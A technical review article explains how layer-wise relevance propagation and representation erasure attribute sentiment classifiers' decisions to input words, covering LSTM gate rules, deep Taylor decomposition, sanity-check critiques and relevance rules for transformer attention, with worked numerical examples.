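# Layer-wise relevance propagation and representation erasure as explanations of neural sentiment classifiers

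## What counts as an explanation of a sentiment classifier's decision?

Sentiment classification means deciding from a text whether its writer has a favourable or unfavourable opinion of something, such as a film or a hotel. The programs that do this best are neural networks, which turn the text into numbers and pass them through many layers of arithmetic. A network learns the settings for that arithmetic from texts that people have already labelled. Once trained, it returns a label and a probability but no reason for the label, and nobody can read a reason directly from its internal numbers.

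Researchers try to work out the reason for a classifier's decision afterwards, usually by scoring how much each input word mattered. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls the result a highlight explanation because it is usually shown by colouring the important words. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) computes the scores by dividing up the network's output, layer by layer, until each word has a share. Representation erasure computes them by removing a word, or part of the network's internal state, and measuring how the output changes.

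Much of the early evidence on both methods comes from networks built between 2015 and 2017, but small dedicated sentiment classifiers are still in use. *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026) found that, on Turkish texts, versions of BERT, a network from 2018, did better when trained on the task than large language models given only instructions. *The Association of Transformer-based Sentiment Analysis with Symptom Distress and Deterioration* (2026) used a five-class BERT classifier released in 2019 to score what people said in psychotherapy sessions.

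### From a sentence to a class

A network first replaces each word with a list of numbers, called the word's embedding. Training adjusts these lists so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis* (Maas, Daly and colleagues, 2011) trained embeddings on film reviews and found that the words closest to "lackluster" were "lame", "laughable", "unimaginative", "uninspired" and "awful". A single position in the list (a dimension) usually has no meaning a person could name, so methods that compute an importance score for each dimension generally add up the scores to get one for the whole word.

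The network then has to combine the words. A recurrent network takes them one at a time and keeps a running summary, the hidden state, which it updates at each word. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with a separate memory and a set of gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies some other number and so controls how much of it gets through. At each word the forget gate scales the old memory, the input gate scales the new content, and the sum of the two becomes the new memory. An output gate then decides how much of the memory enters the hidden state. In symbols, with *t* counting the words:

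c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + i_t · g_t  and  h_t = o_t · tanh(c_t)

Here c is the memory, g the new content, h the hidden state, and f, i and o the three gates; tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1. The network computes the gates from the current word and the previous hidden state. A word can therefore affect the outcome by adding content or by changing how much of the other content is kept, so any method that divides up credit needs a rule for the gates. A bidirectional LSTM consists of two LSTMs, one running from the first word to the last and the other from the last to the first, with their final hidden states joined.

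BERT belongs to a different family, the transformers, which process all the words side by side through a stack of layers instead of keeping a running summary. Each layer updates every word's numbers with a weighted mixture of the other words' numbers, and the weights are called attention weights. For classification, as *BERT* (2018) describes, the network places an artificial marker before the first word and uses the marker's final list of numbers to represent the whole sentence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast classifiers, cites evidence that this list leaves out useful information held in the other words and the middle layers.

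Both kinds of network end in the same way. A last layer computes one number for each class, the class's score (also called the logit). Scores can be negative and have no fixed scale, so a formula called the softmax converts them into probabilities:

P_c = exp(f_c) / Σ_k exp(f_k)

where f_c is the score of class c and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose a five-class network gives a sentence the scores 3.1 for very negative, 2.4 for negative, 0.2 for neutral, −1.0 for positive and −1.9 for very positive. The softmax turns these into about 63%, 32%, 3%, 1% and under 1%, and the network answers "very negative". If the right answer was merely "negative", the log-likelihood of the correct label is the natural logarithm of 0.32, or about −1.15. A log-likelihood of zero would mean complete certainty in the right answer.

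It matters which of these numbers an explanation is about, because scores and probabilities can change differently. Adding 1 to all five scores would leave every probability unchanged, and a word can raise a class's score but lower its probability if it raises a competing score by more. LRP divides the score, whereas the experiments that introduced erasure to sentiment analysis tracked the log-likelihood.

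### The reviews and the two networks

Most of the experiments use one of two collections of film reviews. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank contains 11,855 sentences, divided into 8,544 for training, 1,101 for tuning and 2,210 for testing. Each sentence and the phrases inside it are labelled on a five-class scale from very negative to very positive, with 215,154 phrases in all. A network can therefore learn from "good" and "not good" as separate examples with separate labels. Many papers also report results on a two-class version, which leaves out the neutral sentences.

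The other collection, gathered by Maas and colleagues, consists of 50,000 whole reviews from the Internet Movie Database (IMDB). Half are positive (at least 7 stars out of 10) and half negative (at most 4), and neutral reviews are excluded. Stanford distributes them as the *Large Movie Review Dataset*, with 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing. No film has more than 30 reviews or appears in both sets. In an older collection of 2,000 reviews, 1,299 shared their film with at least one other review, and Maas and colleagues worried that a classifier could do well by memorising which characters' names went with which verdict. One could not detect this from a good accuracy figure, but could from a trustworthy explanation that put most of the weight on a character's name.

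Accuracy on IMDB has risen since Maas and colleagues reached 88.9%. *Poodle* (2025), a study of when small models can replace large ones, measured 93.7% for a large language model on a sample of the reviews and found a BERT classifier competitive with it.

The early findings about LRP and erasure rest largely on two different bidirectional LSTMs, both trained on the Stanford treebank and easy to confuse. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, applied LRP to an already trained network from Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*. The network has embeddings of 60 dimensions and a hidden layer of 60 units. Arras and colleagues measured its accuracy at 46.3% on five classes and 82.9% on two, below the 48.8% and 87.8% that Li and colleagues had reported for their bidirectional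 model.

The erasure experiments used a stronger network. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, reported 52.6% on five classes for their bidirectional LSTM, by their account the best result on the benchmark at the time. They also erased words from a one-directional LSTM (50.1%) and a recurrent network without gates (45.3%). Where the 2016 and 2017 papers single out different words, the cause may therefore be the networks rather than the methods. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, avoided this problem by running both methods on the 46.3% network.

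Neither network is very accurate on the five-class task. The one that Arras and colleagues explained misclassifies more than half of the test sentences, so many of the explanations are of wrong predictions. When the highlighted words look odd, the explanation method may have failed, or it may have correctly shown how a poor classifier made its decision.

### Relevance, faithfulness and plausibility

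A word's relevance is the number that a method assigns to it. In LRP, relevance is a signed share of a score and always refers to a target class. It is positive if the word supports that class and negative if the word counts against it. The researcher chooses the target class. In 2017, Arras and colleagues used the true class of each sentence, even where the network had predicted another. In 2019, Arras and colleagues recommended the predicted class for understanding a single decision, because they had found those explanations more helpful.

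Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two standards for judging such numbers that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. The treebank's test set includes the sentence "it never fails to engage us", whose true label is very positive. An explanation that marked "never fails" as praise would convince English speakers, but it would be unfaithful to the 46.3% network, because that network gets the sentence wrong. The network does respond to "never" in a simpler phrase, since it labels "engages us" positive and "never engages us" negative. Arras and colleagues suspect that the strong negative sentiment of "fails" outweighed the effect of "never" in the full sentence.

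Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people should not judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could tell whether it matched the model's workings would already understand the model and not need the explanation. An explanation that helps people in their work may also be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the classifier when punctuation was highlighted, and so make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the classifier decided. Sun therefore treats usefulness, or utility, as a separate quality from plausibility and faithfulness.

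Complete faithfulness is probably too much to ask. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out part of the computation, so a critic can always find an input on which it misleads. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, and they allow that a method might be good enough for film reviews but not for question answering. They also point out that every coloured sentence assumes the parts of the input contribute independently, which is often untrue of language. The sentiment of "not good" depends on the two words together, and one number per word cannot show that.

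### Gradient saliency, the earlier baseline

Before either method reached sentiment networks, the usual tool was the gradient. For each dimension of each word's embedding, one computes the slope of the target class's score, that is, how fast the score would change if that number rose slightly. Ordinary training software already computes slopes, so this costs almost nothing. Li and colleagues justified the approach in 2015 by treating the score as if it were a straight-line function of the embeddings near the actual input, and took the absolute value of each slope as the saliency of that dimension. Arras and colleagues used the square instead and added the squares up over a word's dimensions:

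R_word = Σ_d (∂f_c / ∂x_d)²

The squared gradient is never negative, so it cannot mark a word as evidence against the target class. Arras and colleagues found that "thrilling" and "must-see" received comparatively high relevance when the target was "very negative". When the target was "very positive", the ten most relevant words in the test set included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully". Words like "into", "what" and "a" were at the bottom of the same ranking, so the squared gradient did separate words with strong content from filler.

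Leaving out the square would not solve the problem. A classifier could have one-dimensional embeddings, with "superb" at +1 and "dull" at −1, and a positive score equal to twice the sum of these numbers. "Superb" then adds 2 to the score and "dull" subtracts 2, but the slope is +2 for both words because raising either number would raise the score at the same rate. The slope measures the score's sensitivity to a change in the word's number, not the word's contribution to the score. Multiplying each slope by the word's number recovers the contributions of +2 and −2. This variant is known as gradient times input.

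The slope can mislead even as a measure of importance. Li and colleagues gave their plain recurrent network the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". Saliency fell entirely on the second clause, yet the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative. When they gave it only "though the plot is interesting", it confidently classified the clause as positive. It must therefore have relied on the first clause, which had almost no saliency. Li and colleagues attribute this to the straight-line approximation, which may be too rough for a strongly curved function.

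LRP and erasure are alternatives to the slope. LRP divides the score among the words, so if the score for "very negative" is 3.1, it calculates how much of the 3.1 came from each word. Erasure measures what changes when a word, a dimension or a hidden unit is removed. For the one-dimensional classifier above, the two methods agree. The share for "dull" is −2, and setting its embedding to zero raises the score by exactly 2. In an LSTM or a transformer, words also alter the gates or attention weights that scale other words, so a word's share of the score can differ from the effect of removing it.

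## How does layer-wise relevance propagation divide a score among the words?

LRP was first developed to explain image classifiers. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) looked for a signed number for each pixel that measures how much it contributed to a classifier's decision that a picture showed, for example, a cat. The numbers had to add up to the classifier's output. In a text classifier, the dimensions of the word embeddings take the place of the pixels.

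To find these numbers, they worked backwards through the network one layer at a time. At every layer the relevance has to add up to the same total, which is the score of the target class:

f_c = Σ_k R_k (last hidden layer) = … = Σ_d R_d (input)

This requirement is called conservation, and it can be met in more than one way. Bach and colleagues define LRP by a set of constraints rather than an algorithm, so procedures that give different results can all qualify. One of their examples divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution. The shares add up correctly, but they all have the same sign as the output, so no input can count against the decision. A usable version of LRP therefore needs a specific rule for each type of layer, and most disputes about LRP concern these rules.

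### From pictures to text

Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) were the first to apply LRP to text, in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*. Their classifier, a convolutional network, sorted posts from twenty online discussion groups by topic. It was trained on 11,314 posts and classified about 80% of the 7,532 test posts correctly. The network slid 800 small pattern detectors along the text, each covering two neighbouring words at a time, and kept only the highest value that each detector reached in the post. When LRP passed the score back through the network, it gave all of a detector's relevance to the word pair that had produced this highest value. Adding up the relevance of a word's 300 embedding dimensions then gave one signed number for the word.

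The signs of the relevance scores were informative. In a post about space, the word "ride" received strongly negative relevance when the target class was not the motorcycling group, whereas its squared gradient indicated mild importance. A follow-up, *What is relevant in a text document?*, describes the same procedure for a simpler classifier that uses word counts.

In 2017 Arras and colleagues extended the method from convolutional topic classifiers to the bidirectional LSTM sentiment classifier with 46.3% accuracy. Most of the method carried over unchanged, but the gates needed a new rule because an LSTM multiplies numbers it has computed from the input, and the earlier rules covered only weighted sums.

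### The backward pass

The network first processes the sentence in an ordinary forward pass, and the program stores the value of every unit. The researcher then chooses a target class. The output unit for that class receives its own score as its relevance, and the other output units receive zero. A backward pass divides this relevance among the units below, one layer at a time, until every embedding dimension has a share. Finally, the program adds up the shares of each word's dimensions. Explaining a second class takes only another backward pass.

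The total can be negative. If a network gives "very positive" a score of −1.9 and the researcher chooses that class, the words' relevances add up to about −1.9.

Most layers compute weighted sums. Let a_i be the value of a unit in the lower layer, w_ij the weight of its connection to unit j in the upper layer, and b_j the bias, a constant that the network learns and adds regardless of the input. The upper unit first computes

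z_j = Σ_i a_i · w_ij + b_j

and the epsilon rule then shares out its relevance R_j as follows:

R_i = Σ_j [ a_i · w_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) ] · R_j

Leaving ε aside, the fraction is the share of z_j that came from unit i. A unit that supplied 30% of the sum gets 30% of the relevance. If a unit's contribution has the opposite sign to the sum, its share of the relevance has the opposite sign to R_j. A lower unit usually feeds several upper units, so its relevance is the sum of the shares it gets from them.

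The constant ε prevents division by zero and limits the very large shares that arise when large contributions nearly cancel. If one input contributes 10 and another −9.9, the sum is 0.1, and without ε a relevance of 1 splits into +100 and −99. Adding ε to the absolute value of the denominator shrinks both shares but loses some relevance. Bach and colleagues note that a very large ε would absorb all the relevance. Arras and colleagues used a small value, 0.001, for the sentiment LSTM.

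After computing its weighted sum, a unit usually applies an activation function, such as tanh or the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. LRP handles this step with the identity rule, which gives the weighted sum the same relevance as the unit's output. The function still affects the result because it determines the value the unit passes to the next layer, and therefore the share of relevance the unit receives from that layer. A unit whose output the ReLU has set to zero contributes nothing to the next layer and gets no relevance.

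### "Not good", worked by hand

A network small enough for mental arithmetic shows how the rules combine. It has one input for each of two words, with the value 1 if the word is present, two hidden units and a score for the negative class:

h1 = ReLU(2·good − not)

h2 = ReLU(3·not)

negative score = 2·h2 − h1

The unit h1 responds to unnegated praise and lowers the negative score, while h2 responds to "not" and raises it. For the phrase "not good", both inputs are 1, so h1 = 2 − 1 = 1, h2 = 3, and the negative score is 6 − 1 = 5.

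The backward pass starts with a relevance of 5, and ε is small enough to ignore. h2 contributed +6 to the 5 and h1 contributed −1, so these are their relevances. The only input to h2 is "not", which receives the whole +6. h1 has a value of 1, the sum of +2 from "good" and −1 from "not". "Good" therefore receives 2/1 of h1's relevance of −1, which is −2, and "not" receives −1/1 of it, which is +1. The totals are +7 for "not" and −2 for "good", which sum to 5.

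"Not" gets the extra +1 because it reduced the activation of a unit that was lowering the negative-class score. The two minus signs cancel, so the rule counts this as support for the negative class. With ε raised to 1, "not" would get about +4.2 and "good" about −0.8. The words would keep their order and signs, but a third of the score would be lost.

Conservation alone does not determine these numbers. If relevance is divided at each layer in proportion to the absolute size of the contributions, "not" gets about +4.5 and "good" about +0.5. A third option, which Bach and colleagues also proposed, treats positive and negative contributions separately and weights them with two factors, α and β. In its strictest version, the α1β0 rule, only positive contributions receive relevance, so all 5 units go through h2 to "not", and "good" gets 0. All three explanations add up to 5, but they differ on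 whether "good" counted against the negative class, for it, or not at all.

### What happens to the biases

The "not good" network has no biases, so the relevances of its words add up exactly to the score. In a real network, a bias contributes to the score without belonging to any word. Suppose a unit receives +2 from one word, −1 from another and +1 from a bias, and that its value and its relevance are both 2. The epsilon rule gives the words +2 and −1, which add up to 1, and the other 1 stays with the bias. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, describe the bias as an extra unit with the constant value 1 and nothing beneath it, so any relevance it receives stays there.

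The alternative is to divide the bias equally among the inputs, as Arras and colleagues did for the topic classifier in 2016. In the example, each word gets another 0.5, which gives +2.5 and −0.5, again totaling 2. For the sentiment LSTM, Arras and colleagues added a switch to the formula and tried both settings. The version that lets the biases absorb relevance did slightly better when they deleted words to check the rankings, and they made it their default.

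Relevance is conserved exactly if the bias is divided equally, but researchers who had this option chose not to use it. That seems sensible, since an equal division credits every word with something that no word caused. Without it, however, a word's relevance in most published examples is only approximately a share of the score, and the relevances can add up to noticeably more or less than the score if the biases are large.

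### The problem of the gates

At every word, an LSTM uses its gates to scale the old memory, the new content and the output. The epsilon rule can divide the sum of the first two, but the multiplications by the gates are a problem. If a gate of 0.5 scales a signal of 0.8, the result is 0.4, and there is no way to tell how much of that came from the gate and how much from the signal, because either one at zero would have made the result zero.

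Four rules have appeared in the literature. In the table, z_g is the gate's value, z_s is the signal's value, and R is the relevance of their product. The last column gives an example with a gate of 0.5, a signal of −0.4 and R = 1.

| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives | Example (gate, signal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0 | R | 0, 1 |
| Proportional | R · z_g / (z_g + z_s) | R · z_s / (z_g + z_s) | 5, −4 |
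| Absolute | R · \|z_g\| / (\|z_g\| + \|z_s\|) | R · \|z_s\| / (\|z_g\| + \|z_s\|) | 0.56, 0.44 |
| Half | R / 2 | R / 2 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Arras and colleagues proposed signal-take-all in their 2017 sentiment study. The proportional rule comes from Ding and colleagues' 2017 work on machine translation and from *RUDDER* (2018), which used LRP to work out which earlier actions had earned a learning program its reward. The half rule also comes from *RUDDER*. Arras and colleagues added the absolute version when they compared the rules in 2019. Any relevance that a gate receives continues through the gate's own weighted sum to the current word and the previous hidden state.

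A weakness of the proportional rule is that it divides by the sum of two numbers that the network never adds. When the numbers have opposite signs, the shares can become very large, as with the 5 and −4 in the table. In their tests on sentiment, Arras and colleagues had to raise the stabilising constant from 0.001 to 0.2 for this rule alone.

Signal-take-all gives the gate no relevance. Arras and colleagues argue that the gate has already had its effect by the time the backward pass reaches the product. Suppose the old memory is 0.8 and the forget gate is 0.5, so that 0.4 of the memory survives, and the new content adds 0.6. The memory is then 1.0, and the epsilon rule gives 40% of its relevance to the old memory. If the forget gate were 0.25, only 0.2 would survive, the new total would be 0.8, and the old memory would receive 25%. The gate therefore controls how much relevance earlier words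 get, even though it receives none. In support of the rule, Arras and colleagues also cite the intention of the LSTM's inventors that gates should regulate the flow of information and not be information themselves.

With this rule, relevance can be passed backward through the whole LSTM. The epsilon rule splits the score among the units of the final hidden state. Each unit's relevance passes through the output gate's product to the memory, where it is split between the retained content and the content added by the last word. The part for the new content goes through another weighted sum to the last word's embedding and the previous hidden state. The part for the old memory moves back one word, where the same steps repeat. In the bidirectional network, each word's relevance is the sum of its shares from the left-to-right and right-to-left LSTMs.

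In their 2019 chapter on LSTMs, Arras and colleagues worked out how this affects early words. They simplified the network so that the new content depends only on the current word. The relevance of that content is then its value multiplied by every later forget gate and by a constant. With forget gates of 0.8, content from twenty words back keeps about 1% of its original weight. This matches what the memory has retained, which supports the rule. However, words far from the end can receive almost no relevance, and Arras and colleagues also propose a redesigned LSTM in which the forget gate is always 1.

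The same redesign cuts the connections from the current input to the remaining gates, so an input can get relevance only through the content it writes. A standard LSTM keeps these connections, so a word like "not" could act by closing a gate on the next word, and signal-take-all would give it no relevance for that. The rule therefore assumes that relevance belongs to the content and not to the gates. Still, the alternatives seem to do worse. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) also gave the gates no relevance, and it cites earlier results suggesting that LRP works badly on LSTMs when the gates receive some. Direct comparisons on sentiment also support this choice. Attention weights in transformers raise a similar problem.

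### Deep Taylor decomposition

The first LRP rules were heuristics. The best-known attempt to derive them from something more general is deep Taylor decomposition, which a group including several of LRP's inventors developed after the 2015 paper. It uses a standard calculus method that approximates a function near a chosen point by a straight line (or its equivalent in several dimensions). For each input, the approximation has a term equal to the slope for that input times the input's distance from the chosen point. If the function is zero at that point, called a root point, the terms add up to approximately the function's value and can serve as relevances. Deep Taylor decomposition applies this method one layer at a time instead of to the whole network at once.

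The result depends on the root point. The unit h1 from the "not good" network computes 2·good − not, and at the input (1, 1) its value is 1. Many other inputs make it zero, and each of them splits the 1 differently:

| Root point (good, not) | How it was reached | Share of "good" | Share of "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | shrink both inputs to zero | 2 | −1 |
| (0.5, 1) | change only inputs with positive weights | 1 | 0 |
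| (0.6, 1.2) | go to the nearest root | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The top row is the epsilon rule with ε = 0, and the middle row is the α1β0 rule. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) derives α1β0 in this way for networks with ReLU units, and recommends different rules for different kinds of input. The derivation also assumes that each unit's relevance equals its value times a positive constant, as *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) states. In the "not good" network, h1 has a value of 1, but the epsilon rule gives it a relevance of −1, which breaks the assumption. A sentiment explanation that shows words counting against a class needs negative relevances like this one, so the derivation gives it little support.

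Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, went further and argued that the theory cannot justify any particular rule. They proved that if the root points stay fixed under small changes to the input, the method reduces to a form of gradient times input. If the root points may move with the input, a suitable choice of them can produce any explanation. The approximation is also valid only when the root point and the input lie in the same region, within which the network's slopes do not change. They tested four rules on 1,000 random inputs to a small random network with three layers, and none met this condition every time.

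They also quote a 2019 overview by LRP's developers that advises users applying LRP to a new task "to ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him". Choosing rules this way selects for plausibility and leaves open whether the resulting explanations are faithful, though it may be good advice for making readable pictures.

Signal-take-all is somewhat better justified than the other three product rules, none of which follows from a deep Taylor decomposition. Arras and colleagues model the relevance of a gated product as the gate times the signal times a constant. This product is zero at a root point, and since a gate never quite reaches zero, the signal must be zero there. The slope with respect to the gate is then also zero, so the gate gets no relevance whichever root point one picks, and the usual complaint that root points are arbitrary does not apply. The argument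 still assumes that the constant really is constant. Also, the tanh flattens out for large signals, so the term for the signal does not exactly equal the relevance to be divided. The two would be equal if the LSTM used a ReLU there.

### Does the explanation depend on the network?

Other critics tested the explanations instead of examining the derivations. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained image network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and compared the explanations before and after. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so an explanation that stays the same cannot reflect that learning. The plain gradient changed, but the maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, hardly changed.

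Adebayo and colleagues did not test LRP directly, but they did test gradient times input, which they noted gives the same result as LRP's epsilon rule in ReLU networks without biases. After they randomised several blocks of layers, the gradient-times-input maps still visibly showed the outline of the bird in the picture. But when the pixels were ranked by their signed values, the ranking lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. This is a reason to show the signs when displaying relevance for text, since a display that shows only the strength of each word's relevance could hide a complete change in the classifier.

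Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested LRP and several related methods on three image networks. With the α1β0 rule, the explanation of why a picture showed a Persian cat was almost identical to the explanation of why it showed a King Charles spaniel. They traced the problem to the rule passing on only positive relevance. Each unit divides its relevance into positive shares, which amounts to averaging, and repeated averaging removes the differences between explanations.

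A small example shows how quickly the choice of target class stops affecting the way relevance is divided. Suppose every layer has two units. The first passes 80% of its relevance to the first unit below and 20% to the second, while the second passes 30% to the first and 70% to the second. If all the relevance starts on the first unit, 80% of it reaches the first unit of the next layer. If it starts on the second, 30% does. This gap of 50 percentage points halves with every further layer, so after ten layers it is about a tenth of a point, and the choice of target class affects little besides the overall scale of the scores.

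Deep Taylor decomposition, in the form its developers recommended for ReLU networks, has this defect by construction. The more general α-β rules also have it at their usual settings, although they pass on some negative relevance. The epsilon rule does not have it, at least with ε set to zero, which is the version Sixt and colleagues tested under the name LRP_z. They fed two random sets of relevances into an upper layer and checked whether the sets became alike on the way down. The two sets became nearly parallel for every method except LRP_z and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that compares the input with a reference input. The paper's summary nevertheless lists "Layer-wise Relevance Propagation" among the methods that fail, which makes the finding sound broader than it is.

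The sentiment studies of 2017 and 2019 used the epsilon rule, so this criticism does not apply to them. Sixt and colleagues cite the 2017 study as the only one they knew of that applied such rules to recurrent networks. They expect rules with purely positive shares to fail in recurrent networks too, because a recurrent network acts like a deep network with one layer per word. However, they left measuring how LSTMs behave to others, and no paper in this exchange randomised the weights of a sentiment LSTM.

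*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), co-written by five of LRP's original developers, replied to the weight-randomisation test. It showed that a map of pure noise scores very well, because two noisy maps never resemble each other, and that gradients in deep ReLU networks look much like noise. It also argued that a faithful explanation should not change completely. If the lower layers ignore a patch of grass, the grass stays irrelevant however the layers above are changed. In a network with connections that skip layers, randomising one layer left the output scores strongly correlated with the original ones. In the paper's own tests, which hid parts of the image, several versions of LRP did better than the gradient methods that had passed the randomisation test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) had already found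 that the result depends on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes on tasks designed to be fairer.

These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change, but they do not answer the cat and spaniel example, where the network stayed the same and only the class being explained changed. Sixt and Landgraf ran a similar test on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects. The α1β0 maps highlighted the right object for the right answer, but did not visibly change when the explanation was for a wrong answer. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) suggests reading such maps as showing the information the network used, not as scores for the inputs. Read that way, they may still be useful, but they could not show whether "good" counted for or against a negative verdict.

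A result reported only as "LRP" is therefore hard to interpret. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which classifies explanation methods and the ways they fail, lists modified backward rules among the hidden choices that a paper must report before readers can judge its explanations. For an LSTM, that means stating the rule for sums, the value of ε, how biases are treated and the rule for products.

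## How is relevance passed back through a transformer?

The epsilon rule works unchanged for much of a transformer. The feed-forward part of each layer consists of weighted sums and activation functions, and the connections that carry a layer's input around it add two lists of numbers. Attention and normalisation are harder to handle because they multiply or divide numbers that all depend on the words.

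### Four operations without a rule

In an attention step, the network computes three lists of numbers for each word, called its query, key and value. To update word j, it multiplies j's query by the key of each word i, dimension by dimension, and adds up the products. This gives a raw score s_ij. The softmax, the formula that also produces the class probabilities, turns j's raw scores into the attention weights p_ij, and the result y_j is the mixture of the words' values with these weights:

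s_ij = (q_j · k_i) / √n

y_j = Σ_i p_ij · v_i

Here n is the number of dimensions in a key. Each layer runs several such steps side by side, known as attention heads. Layers also contain a layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a steady range by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation:

z_d = (x_d − mean(x)) / √(var(x) + δ)

with δ a tiny constant. The rules for sums and activation functions do not cover the query-key product, the softmax, the product of weights and values, or this division.

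Some early work avoided part of the problem. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to find which heads of a translation model mattered, so it could stop the backward pass at the layer of interest, before it reached the input words. Other researchers used existing rules to pass relevance all the way back to the words. Some applied the identity rule to the softmax, which gives each raw score the relevance of its attention weight. But a raw score of zero still produces a positive weight, so it can receive relevance. The next step back must then divide that relevance in proportion to contributions that add up to zero. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) shows an example in which the relevances reached 10^15 and the coloured text looked like random noise.

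### CP-LRP: treat the attention weights as constants

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, started from gradient times input, which matches the epsilon rule in simpler networks, and looked for the places where it stops conserving relevance. Layer normalisation turned out to be the worst. The relevance entering it from above and the relevance leaving it below are related by

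Σ R(x) = [1 − var(x) / (var(x) + δ)] · Σ R(z)

If the variance is 1 and δ is a millionth, only about a millionth of the total relevance is passed back. This is because doubling every input also doubles the standard deviation, which leaves the output practically unchanged, so the slope in that direction is almost zero. Attention also breaks conservation, by an amount that depends on how the raw scores vary together with the content of the words.

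Their remedy, conservative propagation or CP-LRP, treats the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants during the backward pass. Both operations then become ordinary weighted sums. For attention, each dimension of a value receives

R(v_i) = Σ_j [ p_ij · v_i / Σ_m p_mj · v_m ] · R(y_j)

This is the epsilon rule with ε = 0 and the attention weights in place of learned weights. It is also the signal-take-all rule used for the LSTM, with the attention weight as the gate and the value as the signal. Ali and colleagues cite the LSTM work as a precedent.

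Suppose an attention head updates the marker at the start of a sentence using only the words "not" and "good". The raw scores are 1.1 for "not" and 0 for "good", so the attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The words' values, measured by their effect on the negative class's score, are 4 for "not" and −2 for "good". The head's output is 0.75 · 4 − 0.25 · 2 = 2.5, and CP-LRP gives each word its term in this sum, which is +3 for "not" and −0.5 for "good".

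CP-LRP passes no relevance to the queries and keys, so it gives a word no credit for directing attention towards another word, even if that is the only reason the word matters. Signal-take-all likewise gives a word no credit for closing a gate.

### AttnLRP: pass relevance through the weights

Achtibat and colleagues wanted relevance to reach the queries and keys as well. Their version, AttnLRP, splits the relevance of every product equally between its two factors, like the half rule for LSTM gates. They justify this with Shapley values, a way of dividing a joint result among its contributors: a product is zero if either factor is zero, so each factor earns half the credit. For an attention weight, the rule combines the equal split with the epsilon rule for the sum. With d counting the dimensions of a value, and again leaving ε aside:

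R(p_ij) = Σ_d p_ij · v_id · R(y_jd) / (2 · y_jd)

The value v_id receives the same terms, summed over the updated words j instead of over the dimensions.

The relevance of the attention weights then has to pass through the softmax. For one updated word, the rule is

R(s_i) = s_i · [ R(p_i) − p_i · Σ_m R(p_m) ]

which is gradient times input applied to the softmax alone. In the example, the values of "not" and "good" receive 1.5 and −0.25, and so do their attention weights. The softmax rule gives the raw score of "not" 1.1 · (1.5 − 0.75 · 1.25), or about 0.62. The raw score of "good" is zero and gets nothing. Since a raw score is itself a product, half of the 0.62 goes to the marker's query and half to the key of "not".

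| Version | "not" | "good" | Marker | Not passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 3.00 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 1.81 | −0.25 | 0.31 | 0.63 |

The last column shows the relevance that the softmax absorbs. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss of relevance by comparing the softmax to a layer with a bias. Even when all raw scores are zero, the softmax gives each of N words a weight of 1/N, which none of the words caused.

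A drawback is that the result depends on where the raw scores lie relative to zero. If they had been 0 for "not" and −1.1 for "good", the attention weights and the output would have been the same. But the softmax rule would have given its 0.62 to the raw score of "good", and half of that would have gone to the word "good" instead of "not". *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) also examines whether AttnLRP satisfies implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function get the same explanation.

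The two versions treat layer normalisation in essentially the same way, because AttnLRP's identity rule for the division has the same effect as holding the standard deviation constant. They differ in attention and wherever else a network multiplies two computed numbers. The Llama models also multiply computed numbers in their feed-forward layers, so the choice of product rule affects more of a Llama model than of BERT.

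### Both versions as a modified gradient

Both versions can use ordinary network-training software for the backward pass. This software lets a programmer detach a number, so that it keeps its value but the software treats it as a constant when computing gradients. Ali and colleagues pointed out that CP-LRP's rules for attention and normalisation amount to detaching the attention weights and the standard deviation, then computing gradient times input.

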